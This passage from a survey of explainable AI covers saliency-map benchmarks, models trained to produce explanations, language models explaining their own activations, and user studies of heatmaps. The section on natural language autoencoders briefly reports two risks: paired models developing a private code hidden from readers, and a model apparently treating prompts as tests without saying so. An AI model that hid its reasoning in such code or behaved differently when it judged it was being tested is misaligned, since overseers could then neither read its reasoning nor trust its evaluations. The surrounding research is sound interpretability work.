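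Yona and Greenfeld took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. They compared its maps with those of the same network before fine-tuning and those of an untrained network. Both methods again gave the expected result. The fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the other two networks' maps highlighted both photographs.

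This is better evidence than a plausible map of an ordinary photograph, because training favored ignoring the baboon. But the comparison relied on looking at examples, and with an accuracy of 77%, the network may have used the wrong photograph in some pairs. The experiment also could not show whether a method separates two classes that both affect the network's output.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) allows more detailed tests with computer-generated birds. Its 50,000 training images and 500 test images show 50 invented species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the dataset records which pixels belong to each part. A researcher can produce the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls, and compare that fall with the map's values for the beak. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into a valid bird of another species.

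Removing a whole part, such as a bird's beak, avoids leaving grey squares or ragged holes in the image, but it may still confuse a network that has only seen complete birds. The test judges a part's importance by how the network responds when the part is missing, not by a person's opinion about which part should matter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues went further by cutting the network's connections to the bottom of the image, so any map that highlighted that area had to be wrong. Neither kind of test shows whether a method that works on an artificial case works equally well on an ordinary classifier.

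### Benchmarks based on human annotations

Some benchmarks use "ground truth" in a weaker sense. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image datasets, on subjects that range from lung nodules and luggage X-rays to pets. The reference maps for five of them come from people who marked the relevant areas, while the other three use the outline of the main subject.

Two of its measures compare a heatmap with these references. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If a map highlights 30 pixels, the reference covers 40, and they share 20, the overlap is 20/50 = 0.4. In the pointing game, which OpenVINO also used, the map's brightest point must lie inside the reference. The benchmark's third measure, the area under the insertion curve, does not use the reference.

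The results for ResNet-18 on a dataset of men and women show how much depends on the measure:

| Method | Overlap | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |

Integrated gradients has the best overlap but the worst results on the other two measures. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, does well on all three. Its high insertion score is less surprising given that the same 2018 paper by Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both RISE and the insertion test. Another reason for caution is that, in the experiments in *qZACH-ViT*, RISE maps kept a cosine similarity close to 1 after the network's weights were randomized, although the order of the values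 changed more.

Overlap and the pointing game measure plausibility. A faithful map would score badly if the network relied on the background, as in Draelos and Carin's example of the train tracks. A good score would be evidence of faithfulness only if someone had already shown that the network used the annotated area.

### Rebuilding the model's predictions

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that needs neither annotations nor altered inputs. It is based on the idea that an accurate explanation should let someone predict the model's output without running the model. The study covers tables of data, such as medical measurements, not image heatmaps.

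It compares four model-agnostic methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when one feature takes each of its possible values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in a feature. SHAP assigns a contribution to every feature in each case, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each case.

Selbæk and Hammer turn every explanation into one curve per feature. For SHAP, they divide a feature's range into 20 bins and average the contributions in each bin. To predict a new case, they read the value off each curve and add the values to a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average predicted risk of diabetes, 0.35, and the curves give +0.20 for a patient's glucose level and +0.05 for the patient's age. The rebuilt prediction is 0.60. The procedure fits only the baseline, so there is no powerful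 second model to make up for a poor explanation.

Adding up each case's attributions and interpolating between nearby cases would not work. SHAP satisfies completeness, so its attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline. For the toy network, (8, −2) and (5, 1) both add up to 6, and so would an invented pair such as (3, 3). A predictor built from these sums would copy the model no matter how the attributions divided the sum among individual features.

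The main experiment used 13 real datasets, four types of model and 20 splits of the data into training and test sets. R² measures how closely the rebuilt predictions match the actual ones, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. As a control, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve. On the classification tasks, they also measured how well each predictor recovered the true outcomes, using AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

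| Predictor | Agreement with the model (R²) | After shuffling (R²) | True outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original black-box models | – | – | 0.917 |
| Interpretable additive model, fitted directly | – | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted directly | – | – | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

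Shuffling the explanations made the predictors useless, so the test does respond to what the explanations contain. Some established measures failed a similar check. Infidelity, which tests whether attributions match the effect of random changes to the input, did not reliably detect a shuffled explanation. Measures of complexity and sparseness even gave better scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones.

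A predictor built from SHAP comes close to the black box, but a simple additive model fitted directly to the data does slightly better. Neither can represent interactions. If a model multiplies two independent features that are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average effect of each feature is zero, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt predictions are all the same. Selbæk and Hammer prove that PDP gives the best possible additive summary when the features are independent. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP (by 0.005) on artificial data with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real datasets, where features depend on each other.

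The construction would not carry over directly to photographs. A glucose level means the same thing in every row of a table, but the pixel in the centre of a photograph may show a horse's head in one image and sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel's brightness would convey very little.

### Matching the test to the question

A faithful map can fail a test designed for a question other than the one the map answers. Elisha and colleagues call "why a husky?" a pointwise question and "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" a contrastive one. Either kind can concern a single class or a group of classes, as in "why a dog?" or "why a dog and not a cat?"

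Suppose covering two parts of a husky has the following effects:

| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky minus shih-tzu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Snout covered | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fur covered | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

An ordinary deletion test gives a better score to a map that ranks the snout first, because covering the snout lowers the probability of "husky" more than covering the fur does. But with the snout covered, the network still scores "husky" well above the alternative class. Covering the fur nearly removes that gap, so a contrastive map, which is meant to show why the network chose "husky" over the alternative, should rank the fur first.

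For contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues therefore remove the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10%, from 10% to 90%, and track the other class's probability minus the original class's. A higher difference is better. Here, covering the snout raises it from −0.50 to −0.25, and covering the fur instead raises it to −0.05. For a map that answers "why a dog?", they measure the average fall in probability across all the dog classes. They also test whether removing the evidence for one group makes the classes of a second group more probable.

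Their results with ResNet-50 on ImageNet show that the choice of test can reverse a ranking. Integrated gradients beat SHAP on the ordinary deletion test (18.5 to 20.3, where lower is better), but SHAP did better on the contrastive test (15.9 to 13.5, where higher is better). The team had adapted the methods to produce contrastive maps for the second test, which may partly explain the reversal. Grad-CAM beat both methods on both tests, scoring 14.7 on deletion and 22.6 on the contrastive test.

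Iterated integrated attributions, the method that came first on all four new tests, was developed by a team that included three of the same researchers. It also came first on the ordinary deletion test, so its lead does not depend only on the new tests. All these tests still rely on black pixels and share the weaknesses of other deletion tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
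| Random weights or shuffled labels | Whether the map depends on what the network learned | Whether the map identifies what determined a prediction |
| Deletion and insertion | Whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the output, given a particular way of removing them | Whether the sizes and signs of the values are right, or how much of the effect comes from unnatural images |
| Removal and retraining | Whether a new model can learn the label without the highlighted pixels | Whether the original model used those pixels |
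| Tasks with a known answer | Whether a method finds the right evidence in a controlled case | Whether it does so in an ordinary classifier |
| Overlap with human annotations | Whether the map highlights what people expect | Whether the network used the highlighted area |
| Induced predictors | How much of a tabular model's behaviour an additive explanation conveys | Whether a heatmap is faithful, or how features interact |
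| Contrastive deletion | Whether the highlighted pixels separate one class or group from another | What supports a class when there is no comparison |

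## Models trained to output explanations

Developers can also train a model to produce explanations, just as they train it to produce predictions. What readers can learn from such an explanation depends on the training target, which may be a reason someone wrote down, a region someone marked in an image, the output of a slower explanation method, or a measurement of the model itself.

### Learning reasons from people

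A supervisor who trains a new loan officer goes through example applications and gives both the right decision and the reason for it, such as "insufficient salary". Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, train classifiers in the same way. TED stands for "Teaching Explanations for Decisions", and it has four steps:

1. Collect training triples (X, Y, E), which hold the features of a case, the right label and an explanation for that label.
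2. Merge each label with its explanation into a combined class, YE.
3. Train any ordinary classifier to predict YE from X.
4. Split each predicted class back into a label and an explanation.

Their example is a system that recommends cancer treatments and learns from eight patients:

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Combined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
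| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

An ordinary classifier would learn three classes here, but TED learns five. If it puts a new patient in class B4, the user receives treatment B and reason 4. TED can't output a new reason, so an auditor can list in advance every reason it could give for a treatment. The reasons should also make sense to readers, because experts in their own field wrote them.

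Few datasets contain explanations, so Hind and colleagues generated their own for two tests. In the first, they chose the best move for each of 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions by using the first of four rules that applied: win, block the opponent, create a threat, or take an empty square. The rule used was the explanation for the move, so combining nine squares with four explanations gives 36 classes.

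The other test used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with a record of whether each borrower later fell at least 90 days behind on payments. Two simple rules supplied the reasons. These rules matched the real outcomes only 72% of the time. TED requires labels and reasons that agree, so the team changed every label that contradicted the rules.

| | Label accuracy, trained without explanations | Label accuracy, trained with explanations | Explanation accuracy |
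|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loans | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Learning the explanations did not make the labels less accurate. But the loan results measure how well the classifier reproduced two rules, not how well it predicted repayment. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that their way of generating the data may have inflated the numbers.

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, tried versions that do not merge the classes. One is a network with shared early layers and separate final layers for the label and the explanation. Another finds the training cases most similar to the new one and averages their labels and explanations. For photographs of skin lesions, the "explanation" was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images, so it amounts to saying that the lesion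 looks like others in that group. In the version that averages similar cases, showing those cases to a doctor would be faithful to the model because they determine the diagnosis, whereas in the network with separate final layers the explanation does not determine the label.

### Two outputs from one network

The Task and Explanation Network (TENet) also has separate final layers. In *Task and Explanation Network*, Sipper (2024) replaced the last layer of standard image networks with two "heads". One head predicts which of 91 kinds of object are in a photograph, and the other predicts words from the captions people wrote for it. Training minimises the sum of the two heads' errors. For a photograph of a skier, TENet returned the classes "person", "backpack" and "skis", and words such as "snow", "mountain" and "slope".

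TENet always returns three classes and ten words. Task accuracy is the share of the classes that are right, and explanation accuracy is the share of the words that occur in the photograph's captions, so five matching words give 0.5. Over 20 training runs, task accuracy was about 0.63 to 0.64 and explanation accuracy about 0.52 to 0.54. These numbers are better than they look, since a photograph with only one kind of object can't score above 0.33 on the task.

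A more serious problem is that the second head learns what people would say about a scene and, as in the lung networks, nothing makes this match how the network chose the classes. If someone replaced the classification head's weights with random numbers, the classes would become nonsense, but the words would stay the same.

TED does not have this fault, because the label and the reason come from the same output. Its reasons can still misdescribe how the model reached its decision. Suppose every applicant a bank rejected for "insufficient salary" lived in the same district. A classifier could learn to predict "reject, insufficient salary" from the address alone. It would do well on similar test cases, but it would give the same reason to a well-paid applicant from that district. Hind and colleagues aim to replicate a human expert's reasoning and do not claim to probe the model's.

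An experiment with birds shows how little an explainer needs to know about a decision to sound right. Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, attached a sentence-writing network to a classifier of 200 bird species. It learned from sentences in which people described distinctive features, such as a white belly or a yellow bill. Barratt varied what the writing network received and scored its sentences with METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to the human sentences:

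| Input to the writing network | METEOR score |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 |
| The classifier's species probabilities only | 35.0 |
| All activations, classifier with one hidden layer | 36.1 |
| All activations, classifier with two hidden layers | 37.9 |
| All activations, classifier with three hidden layers | 31.7 |

A writing network that received only the species probabilities beat one that received the image features. Barratt suggests that it memorised the best sentence for each species. Such a sentence can't describe how the classifier reached its answer, because the writing network received no information about that. Scores were higher with hidden layers, which Barratt takes as substantial evidence that the activations contain the classifier's reasoning. However, "all activations" also includes the image features, so the improvement might come from the extra information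 about the bird.

### Heatmaps as training targets

Training can also act on a heatmap. Grad-CAM builds its map from feature maps and gradients, and both depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for training to adjust the weights until the map changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, use this in their Guided Attention Inference Network, or GAIN. For each training image, it does the following:

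1. Classify the image and compute the Grad-CAM map for the correct class.
2. Erase the parts of the image where the map is above a threshold.
3. Run the network on what is left, and add the remaining score for the class to the training loss.

Suppose the map for "dog" covers only the face, and the "dog" score is still 2.5 after the face is removed from the image. The network must be using something outside the map, so training adds 2.5 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by spreading the map to the rest of the dog or by making the network stop using the rest. This builds a deletion test into training. On its own, the penalty would also be low for a map that covered the entire image.

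An extended version uses masks, outlines of the object that people have drawn. It adds a penalty for the squared difference between the map and the mask:

loss = classification error + remaining score after erasing + 10 × (map − mask)²

Li and colleagues tested both versions on a network that had learned to recognise boats partly by the water around them. They collected 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. The table shows how often each network was right about whether there was a boat:

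| Test photographs | Ordinary training | GAIN, no masks | GAIN, 9 boat masks | GAIN, 78 boat masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 84% |
| Water without boat | 30% | 62% | 68% | 84% |
| Both kinds together | 36% | 55% | 66% | 84% |

Without masks, GAIN hardly helped with boats on dry land, because boats and water still appeared together in the training images. Adding a few masks was enough to separate boats from water. In another test, a network had to tell which way an industrial camera was facing from small marks on its casing. After ordinary training, it did no better than guessing when the viewpoint and background changed. With boxes drawn around the marks in 40 of the 700 training images, it classified every test image correctly.

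These results show that training the map changed what the network used, because the network's answers changed on photographs chosen to reveal the difference. The map alone could not have shown this, because a map trained to cover the boat is not independent evidence that the network relies on the boat.

The map can also differ from the evidence the network actually uses. In the earlier example with activations of 3 and 1, Grad-CAM was brightest in the top left corner, even though that corner lowered the score. If a person's mask covered that corner, the map would already match it fairly well, and training would do little to change what the network relied on. A trained map is still computed from the network's weights with the same formula. But training may have exploited the formula's faults, so checks such as the boat photographs matter more than they do for an ordinary Grad-CAM map.

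### A map that takes part in the prediction

In *Attention Branch Network*, Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) build the map into the classifier. They split a standard network in two and insert a branch based on CAM at the split. The branch produces one map per class, and averaging each map gives a first set of class probabilities. Another small layer merges the class maps into a single map M, with values between 0 and 1. The rest of the network receives the original feature maps with every activation multiplied by 1 + M, and makes the final prediction. Training minimises the sum of the errors of the first and final predictions.

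Ordinary CAM can reduce a network's accuracy, but this design improved it. On ImageNet, adding CAM to a version of VGGNet raised the error from 26.2% to 27.4%, while adding the attention branch instead lowered it to 25.6%. For ResNet, the attention branch lowered the error from 22.2% to 21.4%.

The prediction now depends on the map, because changing the map changes the activations that reach the later layers. This connects the two more closely than TENet's two heads. Dark areas can still affect the prediction, since an activation of 2 stays at 2 where M is 0 and becomes 3.8 where M is 0.9. Fukui and colleagues also tried multiplying by M alone, which would remove the dark areas, but this was usually slightly less accurate. The map also merges all the classes, so it can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another. It also doesn't show whether a bright area counted for or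 against the final prediction in the later layers.

### Imitating a slower method

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, build an amortised explanation, which imitates a slower method, into a classifier. They first train an ordinary classifier and use SHAP to compute a map of the correct class for every training image. Next, they freeze the classifier's feature extractor and train a second branch beside it. This branch compresses the image into 512 numbers and expands them into a map. A new final classifier receives both the original features and the 512 numbers. The loss has two parts:

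loss = classification error + λ × squared difference between the branch's map and the SHAP map

The setting λ determines how much the imitation counts. After training, one pass gives both a class and a map.

SHAP needed 2,000 evaluations of the classifier for each map. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that comes to as many as 100 million evaluations before the branch can start learning. The method saves computation only if people later want maps for many new images.

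Imitation also adds its own error. Suppose a network is trained to imitate gradient times input for the toy network from earlier. The correct values jump from about (4, −2) for the input (1.01, 1) to about (1, 1) for (0.99, 1). If the imitating network can only give both inputs the same output, and they appear equally often in training, the squared error is smallest when it returns the average, (2.5, −0.5). That is wrong for both inputs, and it gives the second pixel the wrong sign for (0.99, 1).

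Apicella and colleagues tested three classifiers on three sets of photographs, and IMPACTX was more accurate than the original classifier in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points. But the second branch is a sizeable network, so some of the improvement may come from the added capacity rather than the maps.

The SHAP maps explain the earlier classifier, not the one that makes the final prediction, and they always explain the correct class. When the final classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the branch has learned to produce the map for "cat". A user would naturally take this map as the explanation for "dog", and so would be misled when an explanation matters most.

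Apicella and colleagues tested the maps against the final classifier by replacing the highest-ranked regions of example images with noise. The classifier's score fell faster with IMPACTX's maps than with SHAP maps of the same classifier. The Attention Branch Network's maps did worse than SHAP on this test. These comparisons used selected images, so they are weaker evidence than an average over a whole test set.

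### Learning from the model's own response

A network can learn to explain a model from how the model responds to changes in the input, instead of imitating a map that may be outdated. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer does this for a finished classifier, learning from the effects of removing and adding pixels. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) train the predictor and the explanation together. Their network receives the record of a case so far, such as the steps in a loan application, and predicts the next step. An additional output gives each input feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features above 0.5 form the explanation.

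Training then runs the network again, keeping the features in the explanation and replacing all the others with random values. It adds a penalty if the prediction changes and another for long explanations, since keeping the entire input would always preserve the prediction. The network therefore learns to output a small set of features that is sufficient for its own prediction.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on four sets of records from banking and IT support. They compared it with Anchors, which searches for a sufficient set of features after training. The explanations the models were trained to output were sufficient substantially more often than those from Anchors, and they took much less time to produce.

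A sufficient explanation can still omit a feature that mattered. Suppose a network predicts approval whenever an application contains a payslip or a tax return. If an application contains both, either one is sufficient, so the explanation may list only the payslip. The results also depend on the values that replace the omitted features, as in any deletion test.

### Language models that describe themselves

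Language models can already explain their answers in words, but the explanations often have little to do with what produced the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether training could fix this. They kept a target model fixed and trained an explainer, which was either a copy of the target or a different model. It learned to answer three kinds of question:

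- **Feature descriptions:** What kind of text activates a given direction inside the model? If a direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **Activation patching:** What happens if an activation from another text replaces one of the model's own? For "Paris is the capital of", an activation from "Rome is the capital of" might change the answer from "France" to "Italy".
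- **Input ablation:** Would the answer change if part of the input were missing, and what would it become?

For input ablation, the team added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. The correct explanation is easy to establish by running the target model with and without the hint. This is occlusion applied to text, and it provides a training target that does not depend on what people find convincing. Before this training, the model Qwen3-8B predicted in only 0.4% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the team had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

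The main hypothesis was that a model can explain itself better than another model can, because it has privileged access to its own internals. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole answer right, including what the new output would be. Both models, Qwen and Llama, have about 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Target model | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model |
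|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Input ablation | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Input ablation | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |

The activation patching results support the hypothesis, but for input ablation, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues point out that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, and they attribute Qwen's better explanations of Llama to Llama's general weakness as an explainer. Llama was right slightly more often before training, at 21.0%, mainly because it usually repeated the hint.

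For feature descriptions, another model used each description to predict when the direction would be active, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. On complete activations from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 as its own explainer and Qwen scored 21.1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 12.6, so size didn't make up for the difference between models. Its score rose to 33.8 when the team first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 49.3. The advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, which closely related models can share, and not from anything available only to the model itself.

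The activation-patching results also include a good deal of guessing from context. Without the replacement activation, Qwen was still correct about 59.9% of the time. Training changes the copy but not the target, so the copy describes the original model rather than itself.

Asking the explainer about a single hint has little advantage over running the target model again, which always gives the right answer. The explainer is more useful for describing internal features, because the usual search for a good description takes a lot of computation. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final quality on this task, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

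### Checking an explanation by reconstruction

The training of these explainers requires correct answers from some other method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that does not. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for making the recovered activation as close as possible to the original:

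error = ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

Here h is the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the text captures 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 of the variation. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor has no other information about the activation, so a text that could apply to any activation would score close to 0. Taught explanations are not tested in this way. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some texts became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the team first trained the verbaliser to write ordinary summaries. They then checked for a private code by paraphrasing the texts,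 shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

Individual claims are much less reliable. The texts often contained false claims about what the model had just read, and longer training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text contained the name of a source that the passage never mentioned. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims were right more often if they were about the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at several nearby words.

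Changing the explanation and observing the model gives a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model began that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added the difference with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

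The method has also helped people find errors that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the other language long before the model wrote anything in it. This led the team to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

Other claims can't be confirmed this way. The texts sometimes indicate that the model represents a situation as a test, although its written answer never mentions this. The team couldn't check these claims directly, so it made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. The claims became less common or stayed level in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is reasonable evidence that the claims follow something real in the model, but not that any single one is correct. An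 activation can also contain information that has no effect on the answer, so even an accurate text about it may not explain the decision.

### What each kind of training would do with the source tag

The table gives the explanation that each kind of training would probably lead to for a classifier like the one that recognised horses by a source tag. These are inferences from how the training works, not experimental results, and cutting out the tag would still be the way to check them.

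| Method | What ties the explanation to the model | Probable explanation for "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| TED and TENet | Shared layers or a shared output, but no check against the model's behaviour | A mane or a rider, because people would mention these |
| GAIN with masks | A Grad-CAM map, which training pushes towards people's masks | The horse, whether or not the classifier has stopped using the tag |
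| Attention Branch Network | The map changes the activations behind the final prediction | The tag, if strengthening it makes the classification more accurate |
| IMPACTX | Imitation of SHAP maps from an earlier classifier | The tag, if SHAP found it in that classifier |
| Bassan and colleagues' network | A second run with only the selected features | The tag, if it is enough to preserve the prediction |
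| Language models trained on input ablation | The target model's real answers with and without part of the input | The tag, if the training examples included similar removals |
| Natural language autoencoders | Reconstruction of an activation from the text | The tag, if the activation contains it, even when the decision does not depend on it |

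## What people can do with a heatmap

A heatmap can be faithful to a model and still not help the person looking at it. People use heatmaps to find faults in a model, predict its answers, decide whether to accept a particular answer, and learn about the subject of the images. Heatmaps fairly often help people find faults and learn a subject. There is much weaker evidence that they help people decide whether a particular answer is right, which is the decision facing someone who receives a prediction and a map together.

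### Which tasks gained

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. All measured how well people performed a task, not whether they liked or trusted the maps. Of these, 47 compared performance with and without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped in some respect in 55% of the 47, made no difference in 70% and did harm in 30%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so these counts don't show how large or reliable the benefits were.

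How much heatmaps helped people depended more on the task than on the attribution method. They helped most consistently with finding faults like the one in the Clever Hans study. People who saw heatmaps were more likely to notice that a model relied on a misleading feature, and professional developers said in interviews that the maps helped them form and test hypotheses. In two studies, though, people became less willing to recommend a faulty model but did not fully reject it, and some developers stopped searching once they had found one apparent problem.

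Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which people had to predict a model's answers. Whether heatmaps helped depended on what made the prediction hard. They helped when the model relied on a bias and when it correctly separated two very similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when the model kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

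Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether of everyday objects, similar birds or medical conditions. Sayres and colleagues found that the maps improved medical experts' diagnoses when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Heatmaps did help in teaching, where learners who saw them while practising a difficult classification did better in a later test.

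According to Müller, a heatmap shows where a model's evidence is but not what that evidence is, so it helps when people don't know where to look. A highlighted wing can help a learner who doesn't know which part of a bird to look at. A person estimating someone's age already knows to look at the face, and the hard part is judging the age from the wrinkles.

### Maps with no information about the model

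When people do better with a heatmap, the improvement may not come from what the map shows about the model. In some of the studies Müller reviewed, people working with a model outperformed the model alone, but their advantage was similar when the maps were distorted or deliberately uninformative. In the age experiment, people were equally accurate with normal and distorted maps.

How well uninformative maps worked depended on the task. When Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers, they also tried maps computed from the image alone, similar to the output of an edge detector. People did worse with these maps than with no maps, so the benefit of the real maps depended on information about the model.

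Rahimi and Jain ran a similar check on text in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022). They showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had labelled positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the largest gradients, and in the other five, random words. Participants were asked whether the highlighted words strongly supported the label. They said yes 80% of the time for the gradient-based highlights and 52% of the time for the random ones.

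Rahimi and Jain suspect that people invent a connection between the words and the label. Some participants may instead have been agreeing with the label, since the model is usually right and anyone can judge a short review by reading it. In either case, a user's acceptance of an explanation is poor evidence that it describes the model.

### Comparing the map with one's own

A psychological theory accounts for many of these results. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect a model to decide as they would. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and they favour the answer whose map matches best. As a formula, the probability that a person gives to answer c after seeing the map is proportional to

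P(c) × exp(−λ · (1 − similarity))

P(c) is the probability the person gave to answer c before seeing the heatmap. The similarity between the heatmap and the person's own map for c ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. λ sets how much a mismatch counts.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs. The network ResNet-50 had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw two labels for each photograph, the correct one and an alternative, and had to say which one the network had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw heatmaps. Other participants outlined the areas they considered important for each label, which gave the researchers an estimate of the maps people would have drawn.

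Without heatmaps, participants expected the network to be right 73% of the time, but it was right on only a third of these photographs. Heatmaps improved their predictions by 14 percentage points where the network was wrong, and slightly worsened them where it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network's answer less well with the map than without it. The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. A version that used only the participants' prior expectations fitted less well, so the comparison of maps seems to explain part of how people answered.

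This way of reading a map works if the model uses the same kind of evidence as a person. Suppose a photograph shows a horse on the left and a car on the right, with a source tag printed over the car. The classifier answers "horse" because of the tag, and a faithful heatmap highlights only the tag. Before seeing the map, a person who doesn't know about the tag considers "horse" and "car" equally likely. To explain "horse", they would have marked the horse, which has a similarity of 0 to the heatmap. To explain "car", they would have marked the car, which has a similarity of 0.5 if the tag covers a quarter of it.

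With λ = 4, the mismatch factors are e⁻⁴ for "horse" and e⁻² for "car". The second is about 7.4 times the first, so the person now gives "car" a probability of 88%. The map is accurate, but it has made an undecided person confident in the wrong answer. Someone who already knew about the tag would have included it in their own map for "horse" and read the heatmap correctly. This may be why heatmaps are more useful to a developer looking for odd features than to a user who assumes that the model relies on the same features they do.

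### Accepting or overruling a prediction

A good assistant makes people more likely to accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures these two effects separately, because a failure at one may not show in a single accuracy figure. In its puzzle experiment, which includes a group with occlusion heatmaps, the AI gives six right answers and four wrong ones, so a participant who accepted them all would score 60% without judging any of them.

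The separation matters for two of the more realistic experiments on heatmaps. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports both. In one, 48 factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. In the other, 113 radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

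| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps did not slow down either group. Factory workers with heatmaps accepted more correct predictions and caught more mistakes, and 73% of them did better than the AI alone. Radiologists with heatmaps did better because they raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more lesions. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes than colleagues without heatmaps. That last difference may be due to chance, but the results do not support the idea that the maps helped radiologists recognise wrong predictions. A greater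 tendency to agree with the AI could do harm if the AI were less accurate.

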